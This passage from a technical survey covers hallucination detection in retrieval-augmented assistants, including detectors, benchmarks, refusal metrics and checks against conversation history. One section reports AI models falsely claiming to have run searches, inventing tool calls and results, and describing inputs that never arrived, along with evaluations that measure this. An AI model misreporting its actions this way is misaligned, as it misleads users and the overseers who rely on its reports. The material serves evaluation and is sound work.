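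A successor, *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026), uses a two-billion-parameter model that writes out the wrong spans and assigns each a category. It also covers answers based on code and on the output of software tools. Rathmayr and colleagues report that its F1 on RAGTruth is 0.818, compared with 0.792 for LettuceDetect-large. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) build the detector into the answering model and train the two together. They report that the model then hallucinates substantially less, with no loss in the quality or relevance of its language.

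RAGTruth's labels are incomplete. Yu and colleagues describe an earlier project in which two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the replies, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then relabelled the test replies themselves and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as in the original labels. When a detector correctly flags an error that the first annotators missed, the flag counts as a false positive and lowers its precision, so the scores in the comparison table may understate how well some detectors perform. Detectors trained on the original labels may also have learned to overlook the same errors.

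### Reading a model's internal activations

RAGLens is a detector from Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*. A language model reads the question, the passages and the reply, and produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, converts the activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise.

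RAGLens records the highest value each feature reaches in the reply. It keeps the features that carry the most information about whether replies are hallucinated and adds up their separate contributions to get a prediction. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B responds to specific numbers and times that lack support, such as "at the age of 34" when the context contains no age. The more active this feature is, the higher the predicted risk.

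On RAGTruth, RAGLens reached an AUROC of 0.841 for replies written by Llama-2-7B and 0.896 for those written by Llama-2-13B. The best scores among the many other methods compared were 0.746 and 0.850. Xiong and colleagues also showed Llama-2-7B which words RAGLens had flagged and asked it to revise its replies. In a sample of only 45 replies, the share that human annotators considered hallucinated fell from 71% to 56%.

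Rathmayr and colleagues use a simpler method. They average the activations from a middle layer over all the tokens of the reply and fit a linear classifier to the result. Like RAGLens, the method can check replies written by a model other than the one it probes, so it also works for assistants built on closed models such as GPT-4. Reading the activations worked much better than asking the same model for a verdict. For Qwen2.5-3B, the AUROC was 0.879 with the activations and 0.661 with the verdict. Xiong and colleagues found the same pattern and conclude that models hold information that doesn't show up in their answers.

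The passages ought to affect how a model reads a claim that depends on them. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, use this idea to find hallucinated words. An open model reads the same reply twice, once with the passages and once without, and for each token i the method takes the difference between the two activations:

Δh_i = h_i(with passages) − h_i(without passages)

A weak or incoherent change suggests that the token has no basis in the passages. But a word can also depend on the passages indirectly, through earlier words in the reply. If the assistant has already stated the $40 fee, the rest of the sentence may follow from that statement and change little when the passages are removed. The method therefore also calculates how much of the change an earlier part of the reply can explain, and a classifier uses both quantities. A final step smooths the scores, since hallucinated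 words tend to occur next to each other. The method located hallucinated tokens better than five others, including RAGLens, on two benchmarks and with three reading models. Furumai and colleagues had to adapt some of the other methods to work token by token, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

### Why detectors do worse in deployment

Published scores usually come from data that resembles the detector's training data, but a bank's conversations may not resemble it. The Llama-2-7B version of RAGLens, which Xiong and colleagues trained on RAGTruth, had an AUROC of 0.88 on RAGTruth but 0.80 and 0.76 on two other collections. A version trained on a narrower collection scored 0.53 on RAGTruth, barely better than guessing. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports the same problem for representation-based detectors more generally.

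Dialogue is a particular concern because RAGTruth contains none. On another benchmark, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but only 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue.

A detector's F1 also depends on how often the answering model hallucinates. In the comparison by Rathmayr and colleagues, 34.9% of all replies were hallucinated. For the two strongest answering models the rate was about 10%, and there the F1 of the 14B probe fell from 0.763 to about 0.40. When hallucinations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces a large share of the flags. A team with a good assistant should expect a similar drop and should choose its flagging threshold using its own labelled conversations.

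Chen and colleagues identify three more reasons for caution:

- Artificial errors are too easy. Their trained detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on a benchmark whose errors a model had written on request. On naturally occurring errors, no detector they tested reached 0.7.
- Long passages are harder. The LLM judge's F1 on TRIVIA+ was 0.712 when the passages were under 1,000 characters and 0.621 when they exceeded 5,000. For the trained detector it fell from 0.725 to 0.504.
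- Labels from a language model flatter LLM judges. A judge whose prompt included three worked examples had an F1 of 0.929 when a language model supplied the "correct" labels, and 0.692 against human labels.

People find long passages hard too. After two rounds of training, individual annotators in that study were right only about 77% of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six votes on each sentence. If a team checks its detector against one person's labels, some of the detector's apparent errors may be that person's mistakes.

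Cost often decides how to combine detectors. One option is to run a fast detector on every reply and send only suspicious ones to an LLM judge for a claim-by-claim check. *RAGScope* (2026) proposes a screen of this kind that takes milliseconds. Such arrangements need testing, because they don't always help. When Rathmayr and colleagues passed only the uncertain replies from LettuceDetect to a probe, F1 fell by 0.026 to 0.042, whereas averaging both detectors on every reply raised it. (Part of that rise, from 0.804 to 0.820, came from adjusting the weights on the test data.)

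### Evidence never found and evidence overridden

A detector can show that the retrieved passages don't support "$25", but the fix depends on what the search returned. The search needs fixing if it missed the fee schedule. A better search won't help if the schedule was in the prompt and the model used a figure from training instead.

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, try to separate these cases. They divide each question into facets, which are smaller questions that can be answered one at a time. For the bank customer, the facets might be "Is there a fee for closing an account?" and "When does the fee apply?" The program searches for passages for each facet, and a model answers it in three ways: from the passages alone, from the passages and its own knowledge, and with no passages. An entailment model also scores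 how well the passages support the answer. Each facet then goes into one of five categories:

- Failure: the search found nothing relevant, and the model declined to answer from the passages alone.
- Overridden: the search found relevant passages, but the model succeeded only when it could use its own knowledge.
- Misalignment: the passages are on the right topic but contradict the answer or fail to support it.
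- Helpful: the model was wrong without the passages and right with them.
- Robust: the model gave the same correct answer all three ways.

They applied this to 11,007 facets from medical questions and 24,039 from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of facets in each category.

| Questions and model | Failure | Overridden | Misalignment | Helpful | Robust |
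| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.6 | 12.5 | 22.3 | 9.6 | 35.1 |
| Medical, GPT-4o mini | 0.2 | 34.4 | 0.2 | 51.6 | 13.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3-8B | 0.1 | 38.2 | 0.2 | 53.1 | 8.3 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.7 | 32.1 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 18.0 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o mini | 2.8 | 43.6 | 0.7 | 37.3 | 15.6 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 47.1 | 2.7 | 41.0 | 7.2 |

Elchafei and colleagues conclude that models override evidence far more often than searches fail to find it. Their own example gives reason for doubt.

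One facet is which Oklahoma player played in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American football game. The top passage scored 0.82 for similarity to the question, but the entailment model found no support for the answer in any passage. The answering model declined to answer from the passages alone, then gave the correct name, Billy Vessels, when it could use its own knowledge. Elchafei and colleagues label this "overridden". But the passages may not have contained the name, in which case the search failed and the model had no evidence to override.

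The failure column shows the same problem. All three models answered the same facets using the same search method, so the share of facets without evidence should be about the same for each. On the medical questions, it was 20.6% for Gemini and 0.2% or less for the other two. The categories evidently depend on each model's behavior as well as on what the search found, so the "overridden" figures are best read as upper limits. A stricter version would first check whether any passage entails the correct answer. If none does, the search didn't find the evidence. The model has overridden the evidence only if a passage entails the correct answer and the model gives a different one.

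A system can also answer correctly while ignoring the evidence it retrieved. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied search agents, which are models that decide what to search for and reason about the results before answering. A judge assessed whether the reasoning after each search used the results properly. On a set of everyday factual questions, two agents had nearly the same accuracy, 48.0% and 46.8%, but the first used its results properly 68.5% of the time and the second only 25.5%. On HotpotQA, the best rate of proper use was 58.6%. Rewarding agents during training for using the evidence raised this kind of faithfulness by around 14% and also improved accuracy.

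### The same question with and without the evidence

Changing the passages and watching the reply tests more directly whether a model uses them. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this purpose, PFaithBench, in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. Each question comes with two nearly identical contexts, one of which lacks the key information. For the bank customer, the second context would be the same page with the $40 removed. The model must answer only from the context or say that it doesn't know. A faithful model answers correctly when the context is complete and declines when the key information is missing.

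Of the 39 models tested, 35 clearly tended to answer even when the context no longer contained the information, so false acceptances outnumbered false refusals. Some of these answers were still correct. Zhang and colleagues call this "internal knowledge leakage" and found it in every model. In most model families, larger models leaked more. Leakage is dangerous in a bank because a fee recalled from training can be correct, and the problem can go unnoticed, until the fee changes.

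Testing a model separately with and without the evidence would miss much of the problem. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3.6-27B answered 81.4% of questions correctly when the evidence was present and declined to answer 43.4% when it was missing, but it did both for only 33.8% of questions. The best model on this joint measure, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 64.4%.

One part of the benchmark tests overriding directly by giving the model a context that contradicts real-world facts. Qwen3.6-27B answered 89.6% of these questions correctly from the original context, but only 54.2% from the altered one, where the correct answer was the altered fact. It rarely declined to answer, so most of its failures were wrong answers. Many of these were probably real-world facts it had learned in training, although the benchmark doesn't report how many.

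Pairs also make better training data. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a set in which the questions with sufficient evidence came from one source and those with insufficient evidence came from another. The model apparently learned to recognise the source instead of checking the evidence. It answered 63.4% of the unanswerable questions from the first source and declined 61.7% of the answerable questions from the second. After training on matched pairs, those rates fell to 18.1% and 7.7%.

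A team can build a small version of this test from its own logs by taking questions the assistant answered correctly, deleting the sentence containing the answer from the retrieved passages, and running each question again. It could also change a detail in the passage, such as a fee from $40 to $45. If the assistant still answers "$40", it is relying on something other than the passage. An ordinary faithfulness check on the original reply would not have revealed this.

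## Judging replies when the passages do not contain the answer

Suppose the search for the bank customer's question returns only pages about credit cards. "I have no information about closing fees" is then the right reply, but it would be a false refusal if the prompt had included the fee schedule. A faithfulness check can't distinguish the two cases, because the reply makes no claim about fees.

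An answer can also pass the check when the assistant should have declined. If one of the credit card pages says that closing is free, the assistant may reply, "Closing is free." A lenient checker will find support for this in the passage, although the customer asked about a bank account. To catch either error, a labeller has to decide first whether the passages answer the question, and then whether the assistant was right to answer or decline.

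| | The assistant answered | The assistant declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answerable question | Go on to check the claims | False refusal |
| Unanswerable question | False acceptance | Correct refusal |

Each error has its own rate, with its own denominator:

false acceptance rate = unanswerable questions answered / all unanswerable questions

false refusal rate = answerable questions declined / all answerable questions

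Say the bank samples 200 questions, of which 160 are answerable and 40 are not. The assistant declines 12 of the 160 and answers 10 of the 40. Its false refusal rate is 12/160, or 7.5%, and its false acceptance rate is 10/40, or 25%. Dividing both counts by 200 would give 6% and 5%, and false refusals would look like the bigger problem.

The two rates should be reported together, since an assistant that declines every question has a false acceptance rate of zero. The labeller also needs a rule for replies that both decline and answer, such as "I can't find the fee, but banks usually charge about $25." As with hedged errors, it is safer to count this as an answer. A program that searches for phrases like "I can't find" would count it as a refusal.

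### Taking the answer away

Unanswerable questions may be rare in a bank's logs, but a team can make its own. Cho and colleagues built theirs roughly as follows, except that they used them to test detectors, so step 5 is an addition:

1. Take a question with a known correct answer, and note the words in the documents that support it.
2. Search for the passages most similar to a standalone version of the question.
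3. Go down the ranked list. For each passage, ask a language model whether the passage alone answers the question, without outside knowledge. Then ask whether it states or supports the noted words. Keep the passage only if both answers are "no".
4. Stop at ten passages, and have a person read them all.
5. Give the assistant the question with these passages, and see whether it declines.

The similarity between the passage and the question matters because an assistant that declines to give an account fee when it receives a page about branch opening hours may still mistake a credit card fee for the account fee. Zhang and colleagues build matched pairs by deleting one sentence from the page that contains the answer. This tests a different situation, where the search found the right page but the page is incomplete.

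This procedure can fail to remove the answer in two ways. First, step 3 checks passages one at a time, so it can miss an answer split between two of them. For example, one passage might apply an "early exit charge" to accounts closed within six months, and another might list that charge as $40. The person in step 4 should read the passages as a set to catch this. Second, the answer may be in the conversation history, if the assistant quoted the fee two turns earlier, so it is best to pick questions whose answers haven't come up before. The team should also run each question with its original passages, because otherwise an assistant that always declines to answer will pass.

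### Sufficient context

Passages and history are sufficient context for a question if a careful reader could work out a definite answer from them without outside knowledge of the subject. This requirement is stricter than being on topic, and it does not depend on whether the material is true.

| What the search returned | Sufficient for "What does closing it cost?" |
| --- | --- |
| The fee is $40 within six months of opening | Yes, together with the customer's "four months" |
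| The same page, a week after the bank abolished the fee | Yes, although the answer will be false |
| "A fee applies to accounts closed within six months" | No, because the amount is missing |
| The fee for closing a credit card | No |

A page that mentions a fee but not the amount is hard to score in a two-by-two table. It supports a useful partial reply ("There is a fee, but I don't have the amount"), but a labeller who must mark the whole question unanswerable would have to count that reply as a false acceptance. Splitting the question into "Is there a fee?" and "How much is it?" solves this.

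The person or language model judging whether the passages are sufficient should see the question, the history and the passages, but not the reply, because a fluent answer can make a thin passage look adequate. In the rubric of Cho and colleagues, a question is answerable if the document states the answer or a reader can reasonably infer it. Human annotators agreed with one another on 95% of sampled judgements, and a language model agreed with them on 91%. These figures probably overstate how reliable such judgements are, because Cho and colleagues had generated the dialogues from passages that contained the answers, so the annotators would have seen few passages that lacked them.

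### Commercial products and missing answers

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three commercial retrieval products in August 2026. They collected one web page for each of 1,000 short factual questions and uploaded the same pages to OpenAI's file search (running GPT-5.4), Google's File Search (Gemini 3 Flash) and CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6). For 18 questions, the page turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these questions as "knowledge-gap canaries", which a product that relies on its documents should decline. Each product received every question three times, giving 54 canary trials per product.

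A small language model separated refusals from answers. This step needs testing too, because in a trial run the classifier failed without reporting an error, and its fallback would have scored every refusal as a wrong answer. Three language models from different companies then graded the answers without being told which product each came from, and the majority vote set the grade.

A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 4, and a refusal scores 0. If a product has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

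p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

which is positive only when p is above 0.8. Under ordinary accuracy a wrong answer and a refusal both score zero, so guessing never hurts. Any answer to a canary costs 4 points, even a correct one, because it can't have come from the documents.

The table shows the results, with the share of other questions declined calculated from the published counts and rates. This share is in effect a false refusal rate for the whole product, including search.

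| Product | Canary trials answered | Other questions declined | Accuracy | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | About 2% | 94.8% | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 0.2% or less | 96.8% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | About 10% | 86.6% | 0.767 |

Gemini has the highest accuracy partly because it answers questions it should decline. It answered 53 canary questions and got 33 right, evidently from training, while OpenAI's product answered 12 and got 6 right. The difference of 27 correct answers accounts for nearly half of Gemini's lead over OpenAI.

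The authors are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, one of the three vendors, and the paper names no outside funder. They disclose the conflict and have published the logs and every judge's vote. Their product came last of the three on the main score, although its difference from Gemini was not statistically significant. It had the lowest canary rate, but its three questions out of 18 are effectively no different from OpenAI's four. Gemini's canary rate was higher than both, by far too much to be chance.

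The prompts also differed. Those for OpenAI's and Google's products included an explicit instruction to decline when the documents had no answer, but CustomGPT.ai's did not, because of how its platform takes instructions. If this difference had any effect, it should have hurt CustomGPT.ai on the canaries. All the questions were single-turn, in English, and about public facts, so the test provides little evidence about long conversations.

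### Is it the policy or the model?

Do Rosario and colleagues conclude that the risk of hallucination in these products comes mainly from the policy on when to decline, not from faulty generation. Their own counts only partly support this, because most of the factually wrong answers were to questions whose answers were in the documents. This was true of 70 of Gemini's 90 wrong answers and 64 of CustomGPT.ai's 67.

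But canaries made up only 1.8% of the questions. Gemini gave a wrong answer in 37% of canary trials and in 2.4% of the others. At those rates, unanswerable questions would account for most of its wrong answers once they made up about 6% of the total. For CustomGPT.ai, which usually declined, the threshold is about 28%. The policy therefore matters more when users often ask about things the documents don't cover. It probably also matters more for private documents, where the model can't recall the right answer from training. Do Rosario and colleagues suggest this too but didn't test it.

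Gemini's prompt told it to decline, and it answered anyway, so its behavior could just as well be called a failure to follow instructions as a "policy". Do Rosario and colleagues note that nearly all the wrong answers outside the canaries came with retrieved text attached, and infer that the text didn't settle the question. But they didn't check whether the text contained the answer, and Gemini's search attached text to nearly every request. In pilot runs where they did check, the retrieved text contained the correct answer for a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures.

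A refusal may also be the fault of the search rather than the model. CustomGPT.ai's product declined to answer 289 times when the documents did contain the answer, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned no citations. If the model really received nothing from the search, declining was correct and the search needs repair.

Other evidence supports the weaker claim that the decision to answer deserves its own measurement. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash write fresh replies to 404 questions each, and an automatic check labelled 282 of the 808 replies as hallucinations. Of these, 247 were wrong decisions about whether to answer, and only 35 were errors of content. The two models erred in opposite directions:

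| Model | False refusals | False acceptances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 186 | 14 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3 | 44 |

The check found refusals by keyword, so some of the 186 may be partial answers. Still, an instruction to "decline more often" would help one of these models and make the other worse. (The balance in a real deployment can differ again, and the section on field rates covers it.)

### Detectors and refusals

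Detectors do worse on refusals than on anything else in K-FinHallu. The table gives the percentage of each class that models labelled correctly in Cho and colleagues' four-way sorting test, which included 52 refusals of each kind.

| Model | Faithful answers | Hallucinations | False refusals | Correct refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.6 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5 | 64.2 | 9.6 | 65.4 |
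| GPT-5 | 96.9 | 81.0 | 90.4 | 34.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 94.0 | 81.5 | 76.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels | 98.3 | 76.4 | 17.3 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with explanations | 97.2 | 86.4 | 65.4 | 84.6 |

The two refusal columns mean little separately, because a model that labels every refusal "correct" gets 100% in one and 0% in the other, an average of 50%. Llama-3.3-70B comes close to doing this and averages 47%, while GPT-5 averages 62.5% and Gemini-2.5-Pro 68.3%. Because the refusals were stock sentences, a model could tell correct refusals from incorrect ones only by judging whether the context was sufficient. These averages are therefore a harder test of automatic sufficiency judgements than the 91% agreement with annotators.

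The stronger models tend to mark justified refusals as errors. GPT-5 recognised only 18 of the 52 correct refusals. When Cho and colleagues asked it to name the type of error, it raised 44 false alarms on the 404 faithful replies, 29 of them for "false refusal". Cho and colleagues think such models treat refusal itself as a bad sign.

GPT-5's results on false acceptances fit that explanation. The passages lacked the answer in these cases too, yet GPT-5 flagged 36 of 39 in the same naming test. It evidently could detect missing evidence when it had an answer to compare with the passages. But finding no support for one specific fee is easier than establishing that ten similar passages leave a question open, so the bias may not be the full explanation.

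This bias could do harm if a bank tuned its assistant to reduce the number of flags, because the tuning would penalize correct refusals and train the assistant to answer questions it should decline.

Judging whether the passages contain the answer as a separate step, with the reply hidden, should help. The closest evidence is that Qwen3-8B got better at judging both kinds of refusal when its training included explanations that first addressed whether the question was answerable, though it saw the reply throughout. Even this version mislabelled a quarter of the refusals, so a person should review a sample of refusals before anyone relies on a false-refusal rate.

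### Replies written as if a search had worked

Sometimes there are no passages. Suppose a bank's search service times out, and the assistant writes, "I've checked our fee schedule, and closing an account costs $40." The fee is an unsupported addition. "I've checked our fee schedule" is a false statement about what the assistant did, and an evaluator can detect it only by checking a record of the search calls.

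A refusal can mislead in the same way. If the system could not search the documents, "Our documents don't mention a closing fee" falsely implies that it did, and the customer may conclude that there is no fee. An accurate reply would be "I can't search our documents at the moment."

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simple test for this, "Broken Search Tool", which gives the model a task that would normally require a search but makes the search tool unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge the limitation. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. This ratio doesn't show how common the failure is, since 50% against 5% and 1% against 0.1% are both tenfold differences. OpenAI ran the test without the standard prompt its products use to discourage such deception, so the rates in those products may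 differ.

Any team can repeat the test by turning off the search for a sample of questions and counting the replies that don't mention the missing passages. The team doesn't have to judge first whether the passages are sufficient, because it knows the model received none.

Anthropic has a broader category, "input hallucinations". *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, defines them as cases where the model misrepresents its own context by claiming tools it doesn't have or inventing the content of missing inputs. The evaluation used two sets of 500 prompts. One set asked for work that needed unavailable tools, such as reading a file or querying a database. The other referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled placeholders.

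On the prompts about tools, Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating 84.8% of the time, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. On those with missing material it managed 93.8%, and the best earlier model 80.8%. Progress has continued since April. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model hallucinates inputs less often than its predecessors. (The current model is Mythos 5.2, whose November card is the subject of a review by Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.)

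In the terms used for the bank's assistant, describing an attachment that never arrived is a false acceptance, and claiming to have run a query that never ran is a false report of an action. A false report can also corrupt the checking. According to the notes, earlier Claude models often wrote out an invented tool call and its result, as if a database had returned it. If the bank's assistant invented a search this way and the checker took its evidence from the transcript, the invented passage would support the invented fee, and the reply would get a perfect faithfulness score. The checker should therefore take the passages from the search service's own log.

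## Checking a reply against the conversation history

A check against the conversation history has to catch contradictions but accept legitimate differences from earlier turns, since customers change their minds and assistants sometimes correct their own mistakes.

### Contradictions, misread references and legitimate changes

| Earlier in the conversation | Later reply | What happened | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
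| The assistant said that closing costs $40 | "Closing is free for you." | The assistant contradicted itself | History contradiction |
| The customer said that the account is four months old | "Your account is over six months old." | The assistant contradicted the customer | History contradiction |
| The customer brought up a savings account and asked how long "that one" takes to close | The closing time for a checking account | The assistant misread "that one" | Irrelevant reply |
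| The assistant said that closing costs $60 | "I was wrong about the $60. It costs $40." | Correction | None |
| The assistant said that closing costs $40 | "The fee schedule has just changed, and it's now $45." | New evidence | None |
| The customer first said four months, then "Sorry, I opened it eight months ago" | "Then there's no fee." | Update by the customer | None |

When a system misunderstands what a customer is referring to, its reply often contradicts nothing. For example, the closing time it gives for a checking account may be accurate and consistent with everything the customer said. The rewritten search query usually shows whether the mistake happened before the search or in the answering model.

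It helps to record whether the assistant contradicted the customer or itself, because the repairs can differ. An assistant that contradicts the customer may have lost the customer's remark when the conversation became too long for the prompt, while one that contradicts itself may have received different passages in the two turns. *DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,103 dialogues, uses one label, "incoherence", for conflicts with the input, with the context and within the model's own output.

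*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing LLM judges, has a good rule for corrections and new evidence: the assistant may change its position if it explains what changed and why. Suppose the assistant quotes $60 in one turn and the correct $40 in the next, without comment. The customer has two figures and no reason to prefer either. Under this rule, the unexplained change is a history contradiction, and the labeller should also mark the earlier $60 as an evidence contradiction.

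Changes by the customer can be harder to recognise. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) distinguishes explicit revisions, such as "change it to", from implicit conflicts, where a new request clashes with an earlier one that still stands. In the paper's example, a user planning a family trip later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. Similarly, a bank customer might say they want to avoid all fees and then ask to close their four-month-old account today. The assistant should ask whether they accept the $40 fee for closing it.

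Models rarely notice such conflicts. Wang and colleagues tested 16 models on a small set of conversations containing implicit conflicts. The models' replies recognised the conflict 19.8% of the time on average, and the best model's did so 31.7% of the time. When the prompt asked them to classify the user's message as normal, an explicit revision or an implicit conflict, the models identified 25.0% of the implicit conflicts on average. They did much better on the other two categories. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, identified 40% of the implicit conflicts but averaged 85% on normal messages and explicit revisions. The user introduces these conflicts, so they shouldn't be counted as hallucinations. But the results suggest that a detector will recognise an explicit revision such as "change it to" more reliably than an unannounced change of plan.

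A reply can also agree with the whole conversation and still be wrong. If the assistant wrongly quotes a $60 closing fee and later writes, "As I said, closing costs $60", only a check against the passages will find the error, because the later reply matches the history. As with unsupported additions, the assistant's earlier statements are not evidence by themselves. The customer's word is good evidence of when they opened the account, unless the bank's records disagree, but not of what the bank charges.

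### Testing a reply against each earlier turn

Early research, summarised by Wang and colleagues, treated contradiction as a relation between two pieces of text. Dialogue NLI (2019) labelled pairs of sentences from dialogues and speaker descriptions as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Predicting these labels is called natural language inference (NLI). DECODE (2021) tested whether the last message in a dialogue contradicted what came before. For assistants that help with practical tasks, CI-ToD (2021) covered conflicts with the user's query, the history or a knowledge base. CDConv (2022), a Chinese benchmark, separated contradictions within a sentence, contradictions of the history, and confusion about the speakers' roles.

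A model trained on such pairs can check a reply by comparing it with every earlier message:

score = the highest value of c(m, a_n) over all messages m in H_n

Here c(m, a_n) is the predicted probability that the reply a_n contradicts the message m. If the score is above a threshold, the checker flags the reply and shows the message it may contradict. This should catch an assistant that says "Closing your account costs $40" and later "Closing your account is free".

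Checking a reply against each earlier message separately misses conflicts that depend on more than one message. Suppose the assistant explains that there is a fee for closing an account in its first six months, the customer mentions that their account is four months old, and the assistant later says that the customer can close it for free today. The later reply is wrong, but detecting the conflict requires combining the two earlier messages.

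Context also determines whether two sentences refer to the same person or thing. Lewis and colleagues give the example of an assistant that says its brother "lives out of town" in one claim and "lives in the city" in another. Read in isolation, the claims could describe two brothers, so a model shouldn't label them contradictory. The conversation makes clear that there is only one. A lower threshold for contradiction might catch this pair, but it would also flag statements by speakers who do have two brothers.

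Comparing pairs of messages also causes false alarms after updates. Once the customer has corrected "four months" to "eight months", a reply that relies on eight months is right but still conflicts with the original message.

### How VISTA checks a conversation

VISTA, the method from Lewis and colleagues, works through a conversation in order and keeps a list of claims, which they call a knowledge store. For each of the assistant's replies, it follows four steps:

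1. Extract the claims. A language model reads the reply together with the earlier turns. It lists everything the reply states or takes for granted, and replaces words like "it" with names. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" produces one claim about embroidery and another about what the assistant knew.
2. Verify each claim. The model compares the claim with the current passages and with the store. It marks the claim as verified only if they directly support it.
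3. Categorise the rest. Each remaining claim is contradicted, lacking evidence, out-of-scope (mostly opinions and personal experiences) or an abstention.
4. Update the store. Verified and out-of-scope claims go in, and the others stay out.

A developer can also fill the store in advance with facts about the assistant, such as its role as a museum guide. Lewis and colleagues started with an empty store in their experiments.

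In one VISTA example, the assistant remarks that everyone called Elvis the king of rock and roll. A later reply compares Elvis with Michael Jackson, the king of pop, but the passage for that turn covers only Jackson. VISTA can verify what the reply says about Elvis only because the store still contains the earlier claim.

By default, the model receives the full history only in step 1. This is a weakness for a bank, because VISTA extracts claims from the assistant's replies, not the customer's messages. "I opened it four months ago" would therefore enter the store only if the assistant repeated it and VISTA accepted it. If the assistant later said that the account was over six months old, the default version would probably detect that the claim lacked evidence but miss that it contradicted the customer. A team using VISTA should add customers' statements about their own circumstances to the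 store and record who made them.

### VISTA against FActScore and an LLM judge

Lewis and colleagues compared VISTA with FActScore and an LLM judge. FActScore, a 2023 method, splits a text into claims and checks each one against a reference document, while the LLM judge graded the reply as a whole. They ran all three methods on each of eight models to decide whether a reply contained anything unverifiable, including opinions. The table shows the percent accuracy for GPT-5 and the average for the eight models, calculated from the published scores.

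| Dataset | VISTA, GPT-5 | FActScore, GPT-5 | LLM judge, GPT-5 | VISTA, average | FActScore, average | LLM judge, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIS | 60.2 | 59.2 | 57.4 | 61.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |
| BEGIN | 87.2 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 79.9 | 60.8 | 65.7 |
| FaithDial | 79.5 | 67.0 | 64.7 | 75.2 | 58.5 | 55.1 |
| FADE | 63.4 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 64.5 | 55.5 | 54.7 |

VISTA had the highest accuracy in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. The judge was slightly more accurate in the other two, both with Llama-3.1-70B. Lewis and colleagues write that all the reported differences are statistically significant, but their appendix lists 9 of VISTA's 64 comparisons with the other methods as not significant. Two of those nine comparisons are for GPT-5 on AIS, a set of answers to questions asked in conversation.

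Some of the low scores may reflect the datasets' original labels, which often differed from the labels three students gave when they relabelled 227 turns. On those turns, VISTA with GPT-5 was right 92.5% of the time, but marking every turn unverifiable would already have been right 83.3% of the time.

Lewis and colleagues also tested VISTA with parts removed, using DeepSeek-V3 on FaithDial. Accuracy was 81.7% with or without the store, but FaithDial is a poor test of the store because most of its replies depend only on the current passage. Extracting claims without the earlier turns lowered accuracy to 77.2%, and removing the worked examples from the prompts lowered it to 70.2%.

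### The contradiction experiment

Because these benchmarks contain very few contradictions, Lewis and colleagues ran a separate test. From the RGM-Contradictions dataset, they sampled 250 dialogues in which a speaker contradicted one of their own earlier turns and 250 without such a contradiction. They compared four systems: VISTA as designed, VISTA with the full history in the prompts for steps 2 and 3, that full-history version without the store, and a plain LLM judge. The table gives the F1 scores.

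| Model | VISTA | VISTA with full history | Full history, no store | LLM judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.249 | 0.861 | 0.851 | 0.891 |
| GPT-4o | 0.727 | 0.820 | 0.762 | 0.745 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.606 | 0.746 | 0.699 | 0.712 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.346 | 0.727 | 0.500 | 0.650 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.016 | 0.427 | 0.191 | 0.670 |

The full history helped every model. GPT-5's F1 rose from 0.249 to 0.861, mainly because its recall rose from 15.2% to 86.4%. The plain judge's F1 was higher still, at 0.891, so a team with a strong model may not need claim extraction to find contradictions. It would still need extracted claims to find and score unsupported additions.

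Lewis and colleagues report that VISTA with the full history beat the judge for four of the five models. That is true by accuracy, but by F1 it did so for only three. The two measures give different results for Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged almost everything when used as a judge. It caught 94.4% of the contradictions, but only 51.9% of its flags were correct. Flagging all 500 dialogues would have given an F1 of 0.667, practically the same as the Llama judge's 0.670.

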